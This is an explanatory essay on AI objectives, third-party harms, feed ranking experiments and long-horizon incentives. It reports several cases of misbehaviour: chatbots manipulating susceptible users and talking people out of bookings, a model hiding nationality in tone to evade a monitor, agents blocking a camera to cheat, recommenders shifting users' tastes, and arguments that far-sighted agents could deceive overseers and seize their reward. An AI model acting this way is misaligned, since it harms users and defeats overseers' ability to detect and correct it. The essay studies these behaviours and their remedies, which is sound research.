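New knowledge is proportional to people's total effort, and d reflects how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete. When the stock of knowledge, X, is small, keeping it steady takes effort proportional to X². The effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the elasticity of effort, meaning the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The outcome therefore depends on whether ε is above or below 4. The table shows what happens if a small stock of knowledge halves.

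| Elasticity (ε) | Effort needed to keep knowledge steady | Effort people choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls to 1/4 | Falls to 1/2 | Knowledge recovers |
| 6 | Falls to 1/4 | Falls to 1/8 | Knowledge keeps shrinking |

Acemoglu and colleagues call the second outcome knowledge collapse. When the elasticity is above 4, a society that falls below a certain level of knowledge eventually loses all of it, and sufficiently accurate AI causes this from any starting point. Below 4 this does not happen, but more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, and beyond some level of accuracy it leaves people worse off overall.

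An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means a 10% drop in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured how strongly people respond. They cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company wikis. They may also be spending the time they save on harder problems and sharing what they learn.

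The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, which is already untrue in some fields, such as protein design, which Acemoglu and colleagues mention. They show that their main results still hold if AI generates some general knowledge, as long as it can't fully replace human effort, although knowledge then never falls to zero.

The remedy that has attracted most attention is to make AI less accurate. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. This would give some people worse medical or financial advice to protect a stock of knowledge that may not be at risk. Kallel and El Louadi consider this remedy politically infeasible and prefer better ways of pooling what people learn, which always raises welfare in the model. An assistant's objective could encourage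 pooling by giving credit when a solved problem leads to a public explanation, with the user's permission.

### What happens to anything the objective omits?

If an objective omits costs to third parties, the system can cause many of them even with no interest in doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this happens under certain conditions. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. All the attributes compete for limited resources, such as space in a feed. If the system optimises until it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

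The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise something the objective counts. So it would not have finished optimising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of all four, but the objective counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The starting values below are illustrative, and no attribute can fall below zero.

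| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. The true value rises at first, because giving up a little diversity brings in a lot of revenue, but it ends lower than it started. A company that checked the system partway through would conclude that the omissions were harmless.

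A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. An omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough, and a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds when returns diminish, so that each extra unit of revenue matters less or requires giving up more of something else.

Both theorems assume that the objective never changes and that the system pursues it to the limit. Many real systems stop well short of that limit, and some use their resources so poorly that a company could improve everything at once. An omission from the objective that does no harm today may therefore do a lot of harm as optimisation improves.

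One remedy is to forbid the system from changing anything the objective omits. This prevents harm, but in the example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no room to raise revenue or quality, so the true value stays at 16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by also letting people revise the objective as the system works. At each stage, the objective covers only the attribute where a small gain matters most and the one where it matters least, and everything else stays fixed. The system might first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, and then trade well-being for quality until both are 5, which brings the true value to 20, the highest possible. But the designers have to know how much each attribute matters at every stage, and the system has to change the world slowly enough for them to react.

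### Penalties and limits

Once designers can measure a cost to third parties, they can subtract it from the score as a penalty or put a limit on it. To apply a penalty, they multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the value to users.

| Policy | Value to users | Cost to others | Score, weight 0 | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 | −6 |
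| B | 8 | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With a weight of 0, the system ignores other people and picks A. It picks B with a weight of 0.5 and C with a weight of 2. A limit of 3 on the cost rules out A, and the system then picks B because it is better for users than C.

The designers don't need a precise weight here, since any weight between 0.4 and 1.33 leads to B, as does any limit of at least 3 but less than 8. In some cases they need no weight at all. A policy worth 7 to users at a cost of 5 to others is worse than B on both counts, so everyone could agree to reject it. Korinek and Balwit accept that no one can write down a complete ranking of outcomes for society. They think that in practice, social alignment means following a partial ranking that leaves some comparisons open.

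Measurement errors affect penalties and limits differently. Suppose the system detects only half of each cost. With a penalty weight of 0.5, A now scores 8 and B scores 7.25, so the system switches to A, the most harmful policy. A limit of 3 still rules out A, whose measured cost is 4. But a limit gives the system no reason to reduce a cost that is already low enough. If a new policy were worth 7.9 to users and had no cost to others, a system with a limit of 3 would still pick B, while one with a penalty weight of 0.5 would pick the new policy. Designers can use both, with a limit for severe harms and a penalty for the rest.

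Neither method accounts for who bears the cost. A cost of 3 counts the same whether one person bears it all or thirty people share it, unless the designers measure those cases separately. A limit works only if the system obeys it, and profit-seeking agents have often broken rules that appeared only in their instructions.

### Side effects that nobody listed

A penalty for a particular cost helps only if somebody thought of that cost. Some researchers have therefore proposed penalising side effects in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein from 2017, which compares the likely state of the world with what it would have been if the AI system had never existed:

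score = reward for the task − weight × difference from the world without the system

Deciding what counts as a large difference is difficult. Suppose an agent has to free up space on a shared server. It can delete one large dataset that a colleague needs tomorrow, or 400 temporary files that nobody needs. If the penalty is based on the number of files changed, the agent will delete the dataset.

A "considerate" agent instead counts how its actions affect what other people will be able to do afterwards:

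score = reward for the task + weight × change in others' future prospects

Suppose freeing the space is worth 10, the dataset is worth 20 to the colleague, and the weight on the colleague's loss is 1. Deleting the dataset scores 10 − 20 = −10, while deleting the temporary files scores 10. The agent can make the right choice without a rule about datasets, but only if it knows that the colleague has plans for this one.

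An agent rarely knows everyone's plans. It could average its effects over many things that people might want to do, but the average might hide a serious loss to one person. If it avoided making anyone worse off under any possible plan, it could hardly act, since even deleting temporary files might harm someone who wanted them.

A general side-effect penalty also discourages good changes along with bad ones. It would penalize a system for preventing an epidemic, because the world would then be very different from what it would have been otherwise. Counting other people's prospects avoids this problem, because people who stay healthy can do more.

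Researchers have compared side-effect penalties in simple grid worlds, where a program can list everything that might change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect these penalties to be hard to apply reliably elsewhere, because the attributes that matter are numerous and mostly unknown. The methods suit agents that delete files or move objects better than feeds. A feed would need a good model of how people form opinions to detect that a post makes readers dislike their neighbours.

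### People who are not yet born

Future people can't rate a response or answer a survey, so someone else has to estimate the costs to them. The weight of those costs then depends heavily on the discount rate. With an annual rate of r, a cost that arrives in t years has a present value of

cost / (1 + r)^t

A cost of 100 in 50 years counts as about 61 today at an annual discount rate of 1%, but only 9 at 5%. If a policy brings a benefit of 20 today and causes that cost, a system would reject the policy at rates below about 3.3% and adopt it at higher rates.

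Economists often build the rate from three numbers:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of incomes, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The remaining term, δ, reduces the weight given to people's welfare simply because they live later. If δ is 0, η is 1 and incomes grow by 1% a year, the discount rate is 1%. If δ is 2%, η is 1.5 and incomes grow by 2% a year, the discount rate is 5%.

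The growth term is easier to defend, since a given loss of money hurts less when people are richer. But it assumes that growth will continue, and some of the costs being discounted could slow it. A society that had lost much of its shared knowledge might not be richer. A large δ is harder to justify, because being born later doesn't make someone's suffering matter less. A small δ can stand for the chance that nobody will be alive to bear the cost.

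People who can't agree on a discount rate might average the discounted costs that each rate gives. If 1% and 5% are equally plausible, the cost of 100 counts as about 35, which corresponds to a single rate of 2.1%. This is below the midpoint of 3% because the lower rate contributes most of the average.

The discount factor used in training is a poor way to decide how much future costs should count. With a weekly factor of 0.95, a cost one year away counts for 7% of its size, and one 50 years away counts for practically nothing. Raising the factor enough to include the distant cost would also encourage the system to plan its own actions decades ahead. Designers can instead estimate the cost separately, discount it at an annual rate they can defend, and subtract it from the score when the system acts, which includes distant costs in the evaluation without extending the period over which the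 system optimises.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A feed's user can enjoy an angry post while other people suffer from the political hostility it stirs up. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a feed could reduce that hostility. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 Americans either to one of five alternative ranking algorithms or to the usual ranking. The experiment ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election.

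Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the posts each platform was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts. The platforms' own algorithms still chose most of the material. Two of the five tested algorithms only reordered it, using automatic classifiers for "bridging" qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of these also penalized unwanted qualities, including insults and moral outrage, by subtracting half of each of two scores for them.

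The table compares each algorithm's effects with those of the usual ranking. The polarisation measure combines how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends from it. The experience index is based on four questions, including whether people had recently made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them negatively.

| What the algorithm did | Polarisation (SD) | Experience index (SD) | Facebook, minutes a day | X, minutes a day |
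|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised bridging posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Raised bridging posts, lowered toxic ones | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| Added news from reliable sources | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

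Across all five algorithms, a combined measure of polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about 0.003 to 0.05. On a 100-degree "feeling thermometer", people rated their own party about 40 degrees warmer than the other on average. The algorithms narrowed this gap by about 1.5 degrees, although chance could more easily explain this than the fall in the combined measure. Individually, only the algorithm that lowered toxic posts and the one that added news had statistically significant effects on polarisation.

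The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance. If these were independent and none had really changed, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 22%. The polarisation result is more credible than the 22% figure would suggest, because all five estimates are in the same direction and an earlier experiment found something similar.

The experience index fell by 0.038 standard deviations, which Stray and colleagues summarise as more reports of negative experiences. The fall came mainly from the two algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, some of which may have been upsetting or less interesting. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They report a small rise in general trust, but a higher score on their scale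 meant less trust, so this holds only if they reversed the answers first.

Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The rise on X was about 11% of the three minutes a day that participants averaged there on desktop computers. These figures are supposed to cover all five algorithms, but they match those for the two bridging algorithms alone. A simple average of the five estimates for X gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes.

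Still, a less hostile feed on X could also hold people's attention for longer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies once a system can raise its score only by giving something else up, and X's ranking may not have reached that point.

### Other experiments on feeds

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest earlier experiment. It also used a browser extension, but ran only on X and for only ten days, with 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. The extension checked political posts for hostility towards the other party and for anti-democratic attitudes, then showed such posts less to some people and more to others.

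People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The effect was about 2 degrees on the thermometer. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that American attitudes usually take three years to change that much. Repost and favourite rates did not change significantly. Because hostility moved in both directions, the posts themselves are more likely to have caused the change.

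Around the 2020 US election, Meta and academics ran experiments that made Facebook and Instagram feeds chronological, removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political adverts. They found no effect on polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found that switching between X's two feeds did not change how much people disliked the other party.

These results may not conflict. Meta's changes affected hostile posts only indirectly. A chronological feed, for example, shows whatever people's contacts post, however hostile it is. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostility directly, and so did the more successful of the two bridging algorithms. But the algorithm that added news also reduced polarisation without removing anything, so targeting hostility can't be the whole explanation.

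Very small effects are also easy to miss, so failing to find one does not show that it is absent. By a standard calculation, an experiment that surveyed each person once would need about 21,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they compared people's answers with their own earlier ones.

### Is the effect large enough to matter?

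The effect on any one person is negligible. If the algorithms shifted everyone equally, about 51% of their users would be less polarised than the typical person with the usual ranking, compared with 50% if the algorithms had no effect.

Stray and colleagues point out that the gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so a fall of 1.5 degrees reverses two and a half years of growth. The fall is still small, at less than 4% of the gap. Other attempts to reduce polarisation, most of them brief one-off exercises, have averaged a reduction of 5.4 degrees. But it is unclear how long the effect of a single exercise lasts, while a ranking change can reach every user and continue indefinitely.

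The effect could be larger if a platform adopted one of these algorithms for everyone. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it did not change the feeds of participants' friends. Politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for a few thousand people. If bridging posts reached more readers across a platform, some writers would try to be more constructive, but others would learn to use phrases that the classifier wrongly labels as compassionate.

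A more serious doubt is whether lower polarisation makes anyone safer or better treated. The thermometer is a proxy for harms such as discrimination and violence, and support for political violence did not fall in the experiment. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little connection between disliking the other party and supporting violence or undemocratic behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a feed can slightly reduce hostile feelings, but not that third parties benefit.

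On this evidence, ranking changes are not a remedy for political hostility, but their drawbacks are small enough to make them worth testing on a larger scale. This is especially true of the algorithm that raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones, which did not clearly worsen users' experience. A platform could change the ranking for everyone in some cities, on phones as well as computers, and compare those cities with others. It could measure harassment and threats as well as feelings, and see whether people started to write differently.

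## Does a longer horizon give a system reasons to manipulate people?

Scoring a system on what people do months later can reveal harms that don't show up in a day's clicks. But the system may change those people in the meantime, and it can raise its score by making them easier to please.

Suppose a feed can show a reader either ordinary news or posts that provoke outrage. The reader clicks on news 0.6 times per session. The outrage posts get only 0.4 clicks in the first session, but they make the reader want more of them, so they get 0.9 in every later session.

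| Sessions counted | Clicks on news | Clicks on outrage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6 | 8.5 |

The system picks news if it counts only one session and outrage if it counts two or more. If it uses a discount factor instead, it switches to outrage at 0.4, which is an effective horizon of less than two sessions. The system can learn to create a taste for outrage without anyone designing it to, because training reinforces whatever brings the highest total.

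A longer horizon amplifies whatever the score measures, which can be something other than clicks. Suppose the same numbers measure how much someone values each session, with guitar recordings in place of the news and guitar lessons in place of the outrage. The first lesson is frustrating (0.4), but afterward the person values playing more than listening (0.9 against 0.6). A system that counts only one session would never teach anyone the guitar, because the first lesson scores lower than the recordings.

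The arithmetic is identical in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which change is welcome. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) likewise say of their own examples that a different story about the same mathematical model can make an objectionable influence look desirable.

They also prove that a small gain can be enough to give a system a reason to change someone. In their model, a person can change once and cannot change back. If the system would average a higher score with the changed person than it could by leaving them alone, changing them produces a higher score over a long enough horizon. Had outrage settled at 0.61 clicks instead of 0.9, it would still have been ahead of news from the 22nd session on.

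Short horizons also cause problems. For example, they favour clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A system that optimises each reply separately can also change someone over many replies. Anderson and colleagues cite a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew over days into an all-consuming story. The chatbot kept reinforcing the user's sense of urgency while their sleep and eating deteriorated.

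### Evidence from simulated feeds

In a 2022 study of recommenders, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes shift towards what they expect to see. They trained recommenders to maximise engagement either one step at a time or over a long horizon. Other versions had a penalty for shifting users' tastes. The researchers then asked how engaging the chosen items would have been to the same users if their tastes had never changed, and if their tastes had developed from random recommendations.

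| Recommender | Engagement | Appeal to initial tastes | Appeal to tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items that would not have appealed to them before. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender matched people's earlier tastes better than either of the short-horizon ones, so the longer horizon again amplified what the score measured. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system.

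The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would act on the incentive to shift users' tastes. Users with certain tastes behaved more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The experiment therefore shows that a far-sighted recommender can learn to shift tastes, but not how often real recommenders do.

Applying the penalty to real people requires a forecast of their tastes, which nobody can observe directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to make this forecast from past choices. When they used it to train and evaluate recommenders, its estimates correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But they put the unpenalised recommender's total across the three measures at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a model could badly underestimate a shift in its users' tastes.

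Setting a short horizon doesn't always produce a short-sighted system, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one test, cooperating lowered an agent's reward by half a point now and raised it by a full point at the next step. Agents that learned only from their immediate reward usually didn't cooperate, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best. With this loop, many agents cooperated, although the reward was the same and each agent still learned from one step at a time.

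In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop improved predictions but also made users' interests drift faster and further. This happened only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, perhaps because weaker ones could not exploit the opportunity to influence users. Some drift was inevitable because the simulation assumed that showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, but the experiment shows that the choice of training method can increase the drift.

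A company that repeatedly launches whichever version retains the most users is running a weaker outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

### Chatbots that pick out susceptible users

Language models can learn to manipulate people even over a short horizon. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Some users told the model about temptations such as drugs or theft. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them to give in.

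The researchers then made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that checked 50 users at random would have a 36% chance of missing this group entirely. The model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

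Adding safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. In a travel-booking task, using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had gone through. But the chatbot learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

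These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence of what better methods would do. No real users took part. The experiment mostly shows a model exploiting weaknesses that people already have, and shortening its horizon would not prevent that.

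### Whose approval should count?

Asking people later whether they endorse how they have changed may not prevent manipulation, because a system that benefits from a "yes" can gain by influencing the answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content, though the outcome would have horrified her at the start.

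Using Alice's original wishes instead would stop her from changing her mind for good reasons, and the assistant might still try to change her tastes. In another example, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still counts his original wishes.

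The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds flaws in all of them. These five show the main trade-offs:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Later enjoyment can outweigh early objections |
| The person at the end | Early objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The person can't change their mind |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system gets no credit for helping them improve on that |
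| Every version the person could become | Often the system may do nothing at all |

The last option permits a change only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as they would be without the system. This would rule out the assistant's treatment of Alice, but it might also rule out persuading a committed smoker to quit. Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that any formula can settle these cases, but they point out that people help one another acceptably without one.

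### Removing credit for changing the person

Designers can avoid deciding which tastes are best by removing the reward for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as people's political beliefs may be. Their method scores an action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action:

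score of an action = expected reward, with the person's tastes set to what they would have been under the default

If the default in the feed example is ordinary news, the reader never develops a taste for outrage under that default, so the system credits outrage with 0.4 clicks in every session. Over ten sessions, outrage scores 4 and news scores 6. The system still counts all ten sessions, but it gains nothing by creating a taste for outrage.

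The system can still respond to changes it didn't seek. In the paper's example, an agent fetching an ice cream can take a long path for 1 point or a short one for 10, but someone is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, while an agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way. If the person has already fallen in, the second agent takes the short path. Likewise, the feed will show outrage to readers who develop a taste for it elsewhere.

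Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Users' interests drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Some drift remained because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive to change people makes a system safe only if its ordinary behaviour doesn't change them for the worse. If the articles that best match someone's current views also radicalise them, a recommender that chooses articles only to suit those views will still radicalise that person.

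The method also needs an estimate of what would have happened under the default. Experiments alone can't provide this beyond a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. The method removes credit for good changes too. If the guitar student's skill counts as delicate, each lesson scores 0.4 and the system goes back to playing recordings. A tutor needs to be rewarded for changing what its students can do, so its designers would have to leave skill unprotected, though they might protect the students' political views.

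### A far-sighted judge

MONA, a Google DeepMind method, could reward the guitar lesson without giving the system a reason to plan ahead. After each step, such as a reply, an overseer scores the immediate result and adds an approval score for the step's likely later benefit. Farquhar and colleagues train the agent to maximize only that sum at each step, so rewards from later steps don't influence the current one.

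Suppose the feed's overseer expects a guitar lesson to do the user 3 points of good later, outrage to do 2 points of harm, and news to make no difference. Adding the immediate values gives the lesson a score of 3.4, news 0.6 and outrage −1.6. The system learns to offer the lesson without counting any later session.

But the overseer has to forecast the right thing. An overseer who forecast clicks over the next nine sessions would score outrage at 0.4 + 8.1 = 8.5 and news at 0.6 + 5.4 = 6, the same result as before.

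Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. In the first, a Gemini model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards when the tests were correct and when the program passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it had not seen.

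In the second task, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to approve them from the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and its decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing nationality.

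The third task was a small grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent could score twice by blocking the camera first. Using the original project's released data, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that agents with ordinary training cheated this way in 91.5% of games. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9% of games.

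Two of these tasks have only two steps, the third is a toy problem, and none involves a person whose tastes could change. But they show that removing later rewards can prevent plans that an overseer would miss. In the loan task, the monitor detected no mention of nationality in either version, although only one was using it.

### What MONA gives up

MONA agents will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, and some of the lost reward would have come from useful behavior. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who could not see the point of such a move would not approve it, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, both for this reason and because they thought the risks at the time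 were limited.

MONA also doesn't stop an agent from gaining by a single bad step. A flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately, and a persuasive one can mislead the overseer about the reply's consequences. If the overseer is the user, the chatbot still has an incentive to flatter or mislead them. MONA removes only the incentive to influence the user now so that they give higher ratings later.

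Each step also has to be short enough for the overseer to understand. One reply may be a sensible step for a chatbot, but even a single step could do serious harm if an agent can move money or send thousands of emails.

Real overseers are imperfect, so Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera game with one that learned from examples to recognise good behaviour and cheating. The best version never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. This is weak evidence that an imperfect overseer can keep an agent safe, because an agent that fails at the task rarely gets a chance to cheat. This version also trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with around a million in the original, so longer training might have led it to succeed, cheat or both.

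### The case against long-term planners

Some researchers think developers should not build highly capable long-term planners at all. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, that a capable agent maximising reward over a long period has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. People can withhold its reward, so it can gain by preventing them from doing so.

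Suppose an agent can earn 1 point a day, but people withhold the point on one day in ten, so it averages 0.9. If it could seize control of its reward by giving up five days' work, it would lose 4.5 points and then gain an extra 0.1 a day. This would raise its total only if it counted rewards over more than 50 days, including those five. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers AI systems capable of long-term planning particularly dangerous because any plan to take control from people would probably be complex and slow.

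Cohen and colleagues expect safety tests to miss this danger. A capable agent may behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave, and giving it one during a test could be disastrous. They would therefore forbid developers from building "sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to make them.

It is hard to say which agents such a ban should cover. Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that limiting the computing power used in training is not enough, because an agent can do much of its planning while it runs. Most of the systems discussed so far are far from posing this threat. A feed that shifts people's tastes can't seize control of its servers, and in Bansal and colleagues' simulated produce business, most models handled even the delayed effects of their own deliveries poorly. But a company that trains agents over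 ever longer periods to fix that weakness would also be making the kind of system that Cohen and colleagues want to prevent.

### What the judge needs

The evidence from MONA suggests that, at least in simple tasks, an agent doesn't need to consider long-term effects if its judge does. The judge then has to meet conditions that are hard to satisfy when the system gives advice or chooses what appears in a news feed.

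Approval must be based on forecasts of results rather than on observed results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made from the rewritten applications. The first model soon learned to influence those decisions through its tone, and information about nationality began to leak through again. They therefore consider forecasts safer than feedback on observed results for very capable future systems.

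Asking a better forecaster doesn't fully solve this. A company could run a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well each action will turn out. But traders might notice the hint about nationality and correctly predict a high reward without saying why. The overseer would then approve the cheating without understanding it.

The judge also needs to know what the person wants now, and how they came to want it. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on months of simulated conversation in which users' preferences changed after events in their lives. All of them picked the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain, and giving them memory tools didn't fix the problem. An AI judge with this weakness might defend a preference the user has good reason to drop. A judge that noticed the change would still have to work out whether the chatbot had caused it.

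*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes adding long-term measures of users, such as signs that they are losing skills, to chatbot training as rewards or limits. This would address harms that ratings miss. But if the measure came from users' messages, and training rewarded the chatbot for later changes in it, the chatbot could earn reward by getting people to write as if their skills were intact. It would be safer for a judge to forecast how each reply will affect users' skills and check those forecasts with tests the chatbot can't influence.

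A forecaster still has to learn from real outcomes. A company could train it on results from earlier systems and keep it fixed while the new system trains. If the company later updated the forecaster with the new system's results and repeated the cycle, changes that the system had made to its users could start to count in its favour. Using the results only to choose between finished versions is less risky. But this is still an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues tested, and the selection pressure grows with the number of versions the company compares.

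## Who decides what the objective is: users, companies or the law?

A judge that forecasts how a reply will affect someone needs a standard for which effects are good for that person, and no formula provides one. At present, the company that trains the system mostly sets this standard. Users could set part of it themselves, and governments could limit what companies choose.

### A mode that users switch on

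Anderson and colleagues want chatbot companies to offer at least one widely available mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Nobody would have to use it. The default could stay as it is, because immediate approval is a reasonable target for summarising a document or writing code, where the user can judge the result right away.

Users would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. Suppose a user wants help with an angry resignation letter. The concierge writes it, and the collaborator asks what the user wants it to achieve. The coach might point out that they had planned to keep the job until spring.

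Anderson and colleagues think today's assistants act as a compliant concierge for everyone, whatever role a user is implicitly asking for. This could explain why people complained both when ChatGPT flattered them and when it later turned cold.

The role would affect whole conversations as well as tone. The assistant would watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode, before suggesting outside help. When it disagreed, it would briefly explain why, using the evidence or the user's goals, and the user could always overrule it.

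### Is this paternalistic?

A company that trains a chatbot to improve people's lives has to decide what counts as an improvement. Philosophers have long disagreed about this, and Anderson and colleagues don't commit to one doctrine. They argue that momentary feelings are an incomplete guide, using examples such as an athlete who suffers in the gym and is proud afterwards. This is a good reason to reject immediate approval as the only target, but a company can't tell from it what to use instead.

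Suppose a user is deciding whether to leave a well-paid job to look after a parent. Leaving might make them less satisfied with their life but give them a stronger sense of purpose. An AI mode trained on a life-satisfaction questionnaire would tend to recommend keeping the job, while one trained on a measure of purpose would tend to recommend leaving. The user may have chosen "coach" from a menu without knowing which questionnaire that mode was trained on.

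Anderson and colleagues say users should choose the role, see the reasons for any disagreement and be free to leave. They accept that defaults, labels and wording can still steer people, and want audits of those too. Tying the assistant's advice to goals the user has stated also helps, since the assistant could ask this user whether money or time with the parent matters more.

Users who are free to switch modes can leave the coach just when it would be most useful. Someone who picks the coach on Sunday afternoon can switch to the concierge at two in the morning, when they want help with a message they will regret. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the impulsive self cancels the mode that the reflective self chose. One compromise would be to let users decide in advance that a switch takes effect only the next day. Some people would probably want this, since people have accepted limits on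 their phone use that they could not easily override.

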